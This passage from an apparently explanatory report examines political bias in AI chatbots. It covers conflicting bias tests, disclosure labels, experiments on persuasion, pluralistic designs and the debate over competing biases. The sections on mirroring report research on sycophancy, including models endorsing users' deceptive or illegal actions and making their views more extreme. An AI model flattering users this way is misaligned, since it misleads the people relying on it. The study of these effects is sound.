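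A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to see how much the word limit mattered. With the newspaper's instructions, the results were similar to the published ones. Without the word limit, the share of left-only answers fell to 62% for GPT-5.5 and 17% for Claude. Without any of the instructions, it fell to 34% and 9%. One instruction told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side.

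The choice of questions mattered too. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and the newspaper scored support for conquest as the right-leaning answer, though many Republicans would reject it. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On these, with no special instructions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 16% of the time and Claude never did. The newspaper's 80% is therefore a poor estimate of what ChatGPT's users normally see.

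The rerun did not show that GPT-5.5 was unbiased. Under a stricter standard, 73% of its answers to the same disputed questions showed at least some preference for the left, even though most included both sides. The figure for Claude was 30%. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic did the scoring, so Hall's worry about self-grading applies here too. Still, the results show that checking whether an answer includes both sides can understate a slant as well as exaggerate it. An answer can mention a conservative argument in one clause and use the rest to reject it.

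Under the newspaper's standard, an answer can also get credit for too much balance. Only Gemini's answer included an argument for conquest, which was that new territory could strengthen the American economy. It therefore received a "both sides" mark, though a one-sided answer might have been better.

### Why the rankings differ

The ranking of the four largest American chatbot providers in these tests depends on the measure. The comparison is rough because each test used different versions of their models.

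| Provider | Even-handed on paired prompts, November 2025 | Perceived left-wing slant, published May 2025 | Liberal approval minus conservative approval, May 2026 | Left-only answers in 30 words, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | weakest of eight companies | 0.07 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | second strongest | 0.01 (Grok 4.1) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
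| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | between xAI and Google | 0.06 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | strongest | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

Grok's results vary most. It was nearly the most even-handed model in Anthropic's test, and in 2026 its default answers had the smallest gap in approval between liberals and conservatives. Yet Americans in 2025 saw it first as one of the most left-leaning chatbots and then as the most left-leaning. In Phan and colleagues' test, which averages scores for framing and helpfulness, Grok 4.1 Fast came first among the leading models with 67.5% and Grok 4.3 came last with 48.4%.

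Some of this variation reflects real changes between versions. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's prompts and Grok 4.3 scored 53%, a difference too large for the grader alone to explain, though the settings may also have differed. The tests also measure different skills. A chatbot can write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, yet recommend the tax to someone who asks whether it is a good idea. It would then do well on tests that use paired prompts but poorly on tests where readers look for slant.

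An average across issues can also hide biases on individual issues. Stray and colleagues found that Grok's answers appealed more to liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, but more to conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. These leanings largely cancelled out in the overall average of 0.01, but someone who asks Grok about deportation still gets an answer that appeals more to conservatives. A chatbot that alternates between the two parties' positions is no more neutral on any one issue than one that always takes the same side.

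The tests are more consistent about the general direction of bias, and most of the American chatbots they cover lean left in their default answers. Readers of both parties perceived this lean in 2025. Four of the five models in Stray and colleagues' survey got more approval from liberals, and left-only answers outnumbered right-only ones in the Post's results. OpenAI also ranks last of the four providers on every measure in the table, although GPT-5.5 ranked second among the leading models in Phan and colleagues' test, narrowly ahead of several others.

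This agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks because the tests are not independent. The Post reused Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions, and Stray and colleagues consulted the same study when they chose their issues. Different questions might have produced a smaller lean. On school vouchers and the legal protection of hate speech, for example, most of the models' default answers appealed more to conservatives. The size of the lean is also uncertain. A gap of 0.06 or 0.07 in approval is modest, whereas the Post's percentages suggest a much larger lean.

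A provider that just calls its chatbot "neutral" has therefore said almost nothing that anyone can check. xAI could cite Grok 4's 96%, and a critic could respond with Grok 4.3's 53%. A useful claim specifies the version, the questions, the instructions and the standard. For example, a provider could say that Grok 4.1's default answers to 200 questions earned nearly equal approval from American liberals and conservatives. The provider should also choose its test before seeing the results, and publish the results for each issue. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes its chatbot look best, or present opposite slants on abortion and deportation as balance.

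## Telling users which way a chatbot leans

A provider whose chatbot leans left on most tests could try to retrain it or tell users about the lean. Supporters of disclosure think an honest label serves people better than a false claim of neutrality. Someone who knows that an answer on the death penalty comes from a left-leaning chatbot has more reason to look for the other side's case than someone who believes the chatbot is neutral.

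### The "view from nowhere"

Journalists argued about whether to disclose their views long before AI companies did. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, criticised American political reporters for writing as if they had no standpoint. He called this the "view from nowhere", a phrase he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Reporters' views affect which stories they pick and whom they quote, but reporters who place themselves halfway between the parties ask readers to trust them because they have no views. Rosen thought readers increasingly distrusted this pose and would sooner believe reporters who disclosed their standpoint.

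Defenders of impartial reporting describe it as a way of working. The reporter establishes the facts, sets out the range of opinion, makes an initial judgement about which arguments hold up, and keeps her own politics to herself. She can have political views and still do this, just as a referee can have a favourite team and still be fair. If she announces how she votes, half her readers may stop reading before they reach the evidence.

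Openness also has practical limits. The Dish's *Against The View From Nowhere* (2010) quotes a reply to Rosen from the political reporter Marc Ambinder, who was investigating how Rolling Stone came to publish an article about General Stanley McChrystal. Ambinder could have shared everything as he heard it, but he needed to use the information to find out more before he could judge who was responsible. He also knew he wouldn't be able to name all his sources.

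Rosen's criticism applies well to a provider that advertises a neutral chatbot without testing it. But a reporter can disclose her politics because she knows what they are, whereas a chatbot's description of its own leaning is just more generated text. Neuman and colleagues, who asked models to explain their answers, concede that such explanations are unreliable. Disclosure about a chatbot therefore has to be based on measurement, and different tests give conflicting results. The defenders' point also applies to chatbots, since a model that absorbed a leaning in training can still present each side fairly, as GPT-5.4 did when Stray and colleagues told it to write a paragraph for each.

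### Notes, instructions and test results

The most direct form of disclosure is a note on a single answer. Fisher and colleagues call this output transparency and write it as M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)}, where the chatbot M responds to request x with both an answer yᵢ, which has leaning i, and a description b(i) of that leaning. The description could be a score or a sentence. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is the weakest version, because it leaves out which way the answer leans.

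Fisher and colleagues suggest having the model review its own answer and write the note, but warn that this could amplify the bias. A separate program could write it instead. When they wrote in 2025, however, companies offered such programs for detecting unsafe content but none for detecting political slant.

In these tests, models rarely volunteered which way they leaned. When a prompt told the model to answer as a US Republican or Democrat, DeepSeek's R1 labelled the viewpoint in 98% of its answers. When the same questions came without an assigned viewpoint, it labelled its leaning in only 1.3%. In about 21%, it took a side without saying so, although users needed a label there because they hadn't asked for a slant.

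A provider can also publish the system prompt or the longer rulebook it wants its chatbot to follow. Outsiders can then spot an instruction to favour one side, or notice when the provider changes the rules. But a chatbot told to be balanced may still lean to one side because of the text and ratings used to train it.

Test results in the documents released with a new model come closer to what users want to know, as long as they show which way the model leans, as the approval gaps in Stray and colleagues' survey do. Anthropic's even-handedness scores don't show this.

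### The political nutrition label

Fisher and colleagues would put results like these on a "political nutrition label". Their mock-up, for American users writing in English, places an imaginary chatbot on a left–right line for each of several characteristics. The chatbot leans liberal on some of them, but Fisher and colleagues stress that the entries are only illustrative. The table lists the information they suggest including, with an obstacle to supplying each item.

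| Entry | Who could supply it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning on economic questions and on social questions | Anyone able to test the chatbot | Different tests give different answers |
| Leaning for or against the establishment | Anyone able to test the chatbot | People on both left and right distrust institutions, so this needs its own scale |
| Training text | The provider | Most providers keep it secret |
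| Who built, rated and tested the model | The provider | Staff and raters may not want to reveal their politics |
| Separate labels for each country and language | Testers who know local politics | The number of labels grows quickly |

A label that gave only an overall leaning would show Grok 4.1 as almost exactly balanced. Only a label with a line for each issue would show that it leans in opposite directions on abortion and deportation.

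The comparison with food is also imperfect. A calorie is the same in Texas and Stockholm, but "slightly left" means different things in the two places. A cereal's recipe also seldom changes, while a new version of a chatbot can score very differently from the last, as Grok's did on Anthropic's test. A chatbot's label would therefore need a version number and a date.

Companies could fill in the label themselves, since they have the training data, but they also have an interest in looking balanced. Governments could require labels, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for food. Fisher and colleagues warn that a ruling party might abuse this power by requiring the label to state how strongly the model supports the current leader. They also consider neutral civil society organisations, which would be more independent but have little money and usually depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.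 It seems best to split the work, with providers reporting what only they know and several outside groups running the tests, so that no single group's idea of the centre decides the result.

### An experiment with slanted chatbots

Labels can protect people from a slant only if knowing about it helps them resist. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden text added to the participants' messages made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers mentioned possible bias only after the experiment.

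In one task, participants gave their opinions on two little-known subjects, one that liberals tend to support (such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife protection law) and one that conservatives tend to support (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage). They then questioned the chatbot about both and gave their opinions again. On the liberal subjects, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with the neutral one (regression coefficients of 1.44 for Democrats and 1.42 for Republicans). On the conservative subjects, it also moved Democrats to the right (0.98) but had no clear effect on Republicans, who may have had little room to move. The liberal chatbot moved both parties to the left on the conservative subjects (−0.85 for Democrats and −0.79 for Republicans). It had no further effect on the liberal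 subjects, where the neutral chatbot had already raised support.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drew up a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and veterans by 1.8, and added 5.0 to education and 3.4 to welfare. These are changes from participants' first budgets, so they include any change that a neutral chatbot would also have caused. But the groups with slanted chatbots differed significantly from the group with a neutral one in 12 of 16 comparisons.

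About 54% of the people who had used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. They had been swayed about as much as those who noticed no bias, though the researchers caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Recognising a slant afterwards is also different from being told about it at the start.

Knowledge of AI seemed to help slightly, mainly among Democrats discussing the conservative topics, but the evidence is weak. Participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers used these ratings as a control variable. That shows whether knowledgeable people moved further left or right overall, but doesn't isolate the slant's effect on them. The result on noticing bias has the same limitation. The researchers suggest that educating users may be a more robust remedy than changing the models, but this needs a better test.

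### Labels and warnings put to the test

Since 2024, researchers have tested the effect of giving people the information beforehand. Telling them only that a text comes from an AI does very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes, attributing them to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the labels, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

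Telling users about a chatbot's aims limits its influence much more than telling them its content is AI-generated. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. They moved by only 6.3 points when the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its purpose.

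The plain notice probably failed because participants learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of them in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell chatbot users this, and the experiment suggests the rule will do little to limit political influence. However, the fuller notice exposed a campaign that was trying to deceive people. A note that a chatbot leans slightly left is less alarming and might have a smaller effect.

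DiGiuseppe and Robison came closer to testing such a note in their experiment on economic misconceptions. Before talking to GPT-4.1, some of their 2,144 American participants read that its training data favoured sources on the other party's side. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, a drop 28% smaller than without a warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Those who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more.

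This shows that a warning about political bias can make people harder to persuade, but here the warnings helped people keep mistaken beliefs, because the researchers had told the chatbot to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists. Republicans read that the training data leaned towards Democrats, and Democrats read the opposite. The two messages can't both be right about the overall direction, yet the effect did not differ significantly between the parties, so people were responding to the accusation whether or not it was accurate. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could have the same effect as a carefully measured label, so disclosure can't be relied on to make people discount a slant by the right amount.

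Some kinds of influence may be harder to resist even with a warning. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested slanted ways to complete their text. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, the 2,582 participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice its bias or its influence. Warnings before or after the task made no difference. One possible reason is that people can argue with a chatbot that makes a case, but have nothing obvious to argue with when the AI helps them write their own opinion. Outside politics, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people about an AI's mistakes made them less likely to adopt its bias. But an error rate gives people a concrete reason to check each answer,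 which a political leaning may not.

### When the slant comes from the sources

A label on the model would not reflect slant that comes from the websites the chatbot consults. In September 2026 analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions about candidates and issues that 12 partisan websites had recently covered. Six of the sites lean left and six lean right, and all pose as independent local news outlets. Critics call such sites "pink slime". Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such sites were the only sources cited in the text itself. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%.

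These chatbots named their sources, but the names didn't show who was behind them. A reader in Alaska could reasonably take The Alaska Independent or The Alaska Navigator for a local paper. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), American Independent Media is behind the first, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind the second. A useful note would name the owner and its politics next to the citation.

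The analysts chose topics that the sites had covered, so the audit doesn't show that half of all election answers rely on such sites. They also didn't test whether voters believed the answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the analysts think this may be because the left-leaning sites publish far more often. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

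A later investigation supports the general concern. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Providers can apparently keep some of these sites out of their answers, which would protect readers more than a label. But Gemini still cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's test.

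### Choice and accountability

Disclosure is most useful to people who are choosing a chatbot. A voter might want one that shares her politics when she is picking a candidate, and one that opposes them when she is testing her arguments. To choose sensibly, she needs to know how each one leans. Rival biases also can't be expected to balance out if users don't know what they are.

Disclosure also helps critics hold a provider accountable. If a company publishes its chatbot's leaning on each issue and the next version shifts sharply, journalists can ask why. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the hidden instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. But a company can publish false or flattering information, so the researchers want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

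Even the most effective notice in these experiments left about half of the chatbot's influence intact, and conditions were unusually favourable because participants saw it before and throughout the conversation. People who see the same notice every day may stop reading it. Test results in a release document will reach far fewer people than a notice in the chat. A provider should therefore reduce the slant in its default answers as far as it can and disclose what remains, because most users will never look up which way the chatbot leans.

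## Giving varied viewpoints, or matching the user's own

A provider that doubts it can give its chatbot one neutral voice could have it express many viewpoints instead. Advocates call this pluralism, but they use the word for designs that would give users very different answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three of these designs in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and later researchers have kept their terms. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty.

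- An Overton-pluralistic chatbot sets out every reasonable view in one answer, from abolition to wider use. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable chatbot argues from a viewpoint that someone has chosen for it, such as Catholic teaching or libertarianism.
- A distributionally pluralistic chatbot takes one side each time, and takes each side as often as people in some population do. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report that 66% of US adults were in favour in July 2026 and 32% opposed. Of 100 users who asked this chatbot, about 66 would get an answer in favour and 32 an answer against.

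Only the first design shows every user more than one view.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues define the Overton window W(x) as the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. A model M is Overton-pluralistic if its response M(x) = W(x). They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

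Under the second condition, a claim can qualify through popularity alone. In Oliphant and Cerda's survey, 39% of Americans said that the death penalty deters serious crime. That is a significant share of the population, so the claim would qualify even if the research firmly contradicted it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window leads to false balance. They suggest that the chatbot state how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that models of the time did this poorly.

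Someone also has to decide which answers fall inside the window. A provider could survey the public, group similar answers and keep those above a minimum level of support, but whoever sets the minimum then decides which minorities the chatbot ignores. It could ask experts, but they can't review millions of questions. Or it could list the unreasonable answers and allow everything else. Fisher and colleagues borrow the phrase "reasonable pluralism" for this design from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so philosophy gives little help.

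A chatbot can also invent views that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore recommends measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that appear in the answer, and validity, the share of views in the answer that people hold. If people hold five views and a chatbot lists eight, four of which match, its coverage is 80% and its validity is 50%. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from online debates, found that models do overestimate how many viewpoints a debate contains.

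### OvertonScore

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) relied on the public to define the Overton window. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions. Fifteen were political questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of slant, and the rest covered subjects such as religion, work and family. For each of three questions, a participant wrote her own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

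A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it is at least 4 out of 5, where 4 means "mostly represented". A model's coverage of a question is the share of viewpoints its answer covers, and its OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

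On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two: support for stricter laws, which 61% of participants held, and a mixed position, which 5% held. Its coverage was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

After adjusting for question difficulty, overall scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint in every answer would have scored 0.17. The political questions were harder, with scores from 0.22 to 0.36. DeepSeek V3, which had the highest overall score, came last on those questions, and o4-mini came first, so a model that covers many views about family life may still do badly on tariffs.

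The death penalty results show a weakness in counting the viewpoints a chatbot covers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of nine viewpoints, but only 3.3% of the participants held them. About 60 people answered each question, so each of those two viewpoints was held by one person. o4-mini covered six of the nine, yet more than half of the participants held the other three. The weighted score is therefore a better guide to how much of the public a chatbot represents. Only DeepSeek V3 (0.53) had a higher weighted score than a hypothetical answer that covered just the most common viewpoint on every question (0.52).

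A perfect score may also be impossible for any single answer. Some people in Stray and colleagues' survey objected to seeing the other side's case at all, and people who feel this way are unlikely to feel "mostly represented" by an answer that includes it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later estimated scores for newer models on the political questions by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. Gemini's low score is surprising because Google's chatbots do well on most tests of slant. One explanation is that a bland, centrist answer can seem unslanted while leaving out what most people think. Among the seven models that appear in both studies, those with higher coverage tended to have a stronger perceived slant, but the correlation was moderate (0.41 in absolute value) and seven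 models are too few to establish a trade-off.

### Length and overload

Covering every view makes answers long. At 40 words each, the nine viewpoints on the death penalty would need 360 words, and the 17 that the program found on defunding the police would need 680. Fisher and colleagues warn that such answers become verbose, include irrelevant material for the sake of coverage, and can overload the reader. A user who stops reading early sees only the views that the chatbot put first.

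Developers' usual training already pushes models somewhat toward giving varied viewpoints. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, this training makes answers longer and puts into each one information that the model would otherwise have spread over several attempts. A sensible compromise is to give the few positions that most people hold and offer the rest on request.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real online discussions. The models covered less of that range when users revealed their own beliefs.

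### Steering a chatbot to a viewpoint

Some users want one viewpoint, and a steerable chatbot supplies it by faithfully reflecting a chosen attribute, such as a religion or a school of thought. This is easiest when the attribute implies a definite answer. It is harder with groups of people, because their members disagree. For example, a chatbot told to answer "as a Democrat" on the death penalty can't be faithful to all Democrats. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 51% favour the death penalty and 48% oppose it. Most liberal Democrats (62%) are opposed, while the same share of moderate and conservative Democrats are in favour.

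In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer like each of 13 American groups, treating each group's most common survey answer as the right one. Applied to the July 2026 figures, this method would teach the "Democratic" model to support executions. The models also matched Democrats' answers better than Republicans' before training, and the gap roughly doubled because the Democratic version improved more.

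Many models can also be steered in only some political directions. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for ones that combine free markets with personal liberty. Most would argue for views further left than their own. A libertarian who wants help with an essay therefore gets less of it than a socialist does, and a paired-prompt test detects this kind of unfairness.

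### Whether mirroring is neutral

A provider could go further and match the chatbot's political bias to each user's own. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality. The case for calling it neutral is that every user gets the same service, an assistant that shares her politics.

The term "mirroring" comes from therapy, where a therapist repeats a patient's thought to stay neutral and help the patient examine it. A therapist who repeats "my brother is selfish" isn't endorsing the claim, but a chatbot that mirrors a user's support for the death penalty supplies new arguments for it, and the user may take its agreement as an independent opinion. A neighbour who opposes the death penalty gets the same encouragement for the opposite view. Mirroring can therefore be neutral between users even though each of them hears only their own side.

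Matching the user's views also comes close to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. For example, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that a chatbot will probably agree with someone who suspects films are getting longer, and also with someone who suspects they are getting shorter. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Milder sycophancy is widespread. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, including actions that were deceptive or illegal.

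Users tend to like chatbots that agree with them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 participants. Agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and their confidence less justified. The researchers describe people as blind to the sycophancy, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*.

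This preference seems to conflict with Hall's finding that Democrats and Republicans both rate neutral answers highest. Hall suggests that people want neutrality when they stop to consider it and agreement while they are chatting. If so, a provider that measures satisfaction by how long people keep chatting will drift towards mirroring users' views. Joshi (2024) argues in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* that companies have an incentive to give each customer the answer she paid for, which could leave her in a "filter bubble of one".

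Other studies suggest that ordinary chatbots may not have this effect. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions in 30 situations from economics and social science. The model flattered them and offered more considerations on the side they already favoured, yet its advice moved them away from their initial leanings on average. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted otherwise. Perhaps even a flattering answer mentions a few points the user hadn't considered. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes conversations with six leading models that barely changed partisan polarisation, whereas organised group discussions, known as deliberative polls, often reduce it. The institute suspects that sycophancy explains the difference but isn't sure.

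Evidence that mirroring leaves people less informed is more limited. Hall writes in Free Systems that research suggests it does, which is plausible because a user who never sees the opposing case can't learn it. But the best experiments on political knowledge test chatbots that work from official sources. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures, while others used an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This shows that a chatbot can inform people without taking their side, but the experiment didn't compare it with a chatbot that mirrors users' views.

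### Requested and inferred viewpoints

Much of the objection to mirroring disappears if the user asks for the viewpoint. The Los Angeles voter who told Claude that she wanted progressive sources knew what she was getting and could have asked for conservative ones. The objection still holds if a chatbot guesses a user's politics from her tone or earlier conversations and adjusts its answer without telling her. Hall gives the example of someone who asks whether states should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. If her earlier conversations showed support for transgender rights, a chatbot could give her the best case against restrictions and leave out that some European countries have tightened their rules.

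A chatbot may also guess a user's views wrongly. One that assumed every Democrat opposes the death penalty would misjudge about half of them. Hall adds that people who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry or testing a position they don't hold.

Models differ in how readily they infer a viewpoint. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) showed models up to nine sample questions on subjects such as guns and vaccines, with all left-wing or all right-wing answers, and then asked about other political subjects. The more samples a model saw, the further its answers moved. But when the researchers reworded the new questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the wrong direction, so they had probably picked up a pattern in the format rather than a political outlook. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano adapted as expected in both tests.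 If other new models can do the same, users may get politically tailored answers without asking for them, much as strong conservatives did when DeepSeek V4 Flash gave them far more restrictive answers on abortion.

Hall built a prototype of the open choice he wants companies to offer. A menu after the neutral answer lets users ask for another from a labelled perspective, such as a libertarian one. He also sketches two alternatives. One shows answers from different perspectives side by side, which ensures that users are shown more than one view but gives them more to read. The other asks users to choose a perspective before they start, which is tiresome when most conversations have nothing to do with politics. A company could let political groups write the perspectives, since its own version of conservatism might be a caricature. The menu seems best for a default answer, though Hall concedes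 that it will achieve little if few people click.

### Answering in proportion to public opinion

Distributional pluralism is clearly useful in research. A model that answers as the public does could help a pollster test a questionnaire before paying for real respondents. But it has serious faults as a way to answer individual users. Each user would hear only one side, chosen at random in proportion to its public support, and might hear the opposite if she asked again the next day. A supporter of the death penalty might compare this to proportional representation, in which the larger side gets more seats, but members of a parliament also hear one another.

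Copying the public isn't neutral either, because it gives the majority's case about twice as many readers as the minority's. A majority can also be wrong. American support for the death penalty rose from 60% in April 2021 to 66% in July 2026, but that doesn't show that executions became more just. Sorensen and colleagues note that a chatbot designed this way would repeat common opinions most often, even harmful ones, unless the provider first removed unreasonable ones.

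It also isn't obvious which poll figures a chatbot should copy. In August 2020, the Pew Research Center found 65% support for the death penalty when it surveyed people online and 52% when it surveyed them by telephone. In its July 2026 survey, 68% of Americans called the death penalty morally justified for crimes like murder. A month earlier, Gallup found that 52% considered it morally acceptable, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026). Gallup's question was more general, which may explain part of the gap. A chatbot can avoid most of these problems by reporting the polls, with their dates and wording, alongside the arguments for each side.

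### Several answers at once

Some systems show separate viewpoints side by side. DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado and McIntosh describe in The Fulcrum, gives three answers to every question. The developers trained the left-wing answers on publications such as The New Yorker and the right-wing ones on publications such as National Review. The third answer is meant to integrate the two, and its training text came from McIntosh's think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution. That answer is also a political position, but readers may take it as the verdict because it comes last and is presented as rising above the others. The developers admit that it sometimes falls short, and they report no measurements of whether the system reduces polarisation.

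Other designs combine several models internally. Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, supplements a main model with modules that represent different communities. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that its developers mostly tested whether one answer looked more pluralistic than another, which doesn't show whether members of those communities would feel represented. Their own data suggest a limit to what combining similar models can achieve. An answer credited with every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered would have scored only 0.69.

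A single model can also learn from several imagined people. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model identifies the people with a stake in a question, simulates how they would judge possible answers, and trains on the results. The method reduced sycophancy on all four sets of test questions, and no rival method matched it on every set. The tests measured how far a model flatters users or sides with them, so they don't show that the model's political answers became more balanced.

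The most direct evidence of an effect on users comes from *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025). It reports three experiments in which young adults used a chatbot that presented several parties' positions from their official documents. They learned more about where the parties stood, and their opinions of the parties didn't change. Many disputes have no such documents, and for those a provider would have to choose who speaks for each side.

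## The argument that rival biases offset one another

People can hear several viewpoints by using several chatbots. According to the offsetting argument, if one company's chatbot leans left and a rival's leans right, perhaps neither company needs to provide balance, because the public as a whole hears both sides. This argument appeals to people who doubt that anyone can define neutrality well enough to require it.

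Soon after the Gemini controversy of February 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no system can seem unbiased to everyone, because any change that satisfies one group makes the system look biased to another (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). "The only solution that I see is diversity," he said. He wanted companies to release models that anyone can download and adapt, so that communities could build chatbots around their own values, within some basic safety limits. In a later talk, quoted in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that society needs many different AI assistants "for the same reason we need a high diversity of the press".

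Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison with the press. A country with a socialist newspaper and a conservative one is freer than a country with a single, officially balanced newspaper. Whoever sets a common standard of neutrality gains power over what everybody reads, and a mistake in the standard affects all readers. Rival newspapers also have a motive to catch each other's errors. At a Hoover Institution conference in March 2025, several participants expected a market of models with different political values to emerge. They accepted that it might create echo chambers, but preferred it to a few companies imposing their beliefs on everyone.

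### From Mill to the Fairness Doctrine

*Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) traces the liberal case for a free press to John Milton's 1644 speech against the licensing of printing. John Stuart Mill's version is closer to the offsetting argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), he welcomed partisan defenders of unpopular truths as long as popular opinion was itself one-sided, because they were energetic and forced others to notice the part of the truth they defended. He thought that bystanders, rather than the partisans themselves, learned from the clash, and that errors hardened into prejudices when people listened to only one side.

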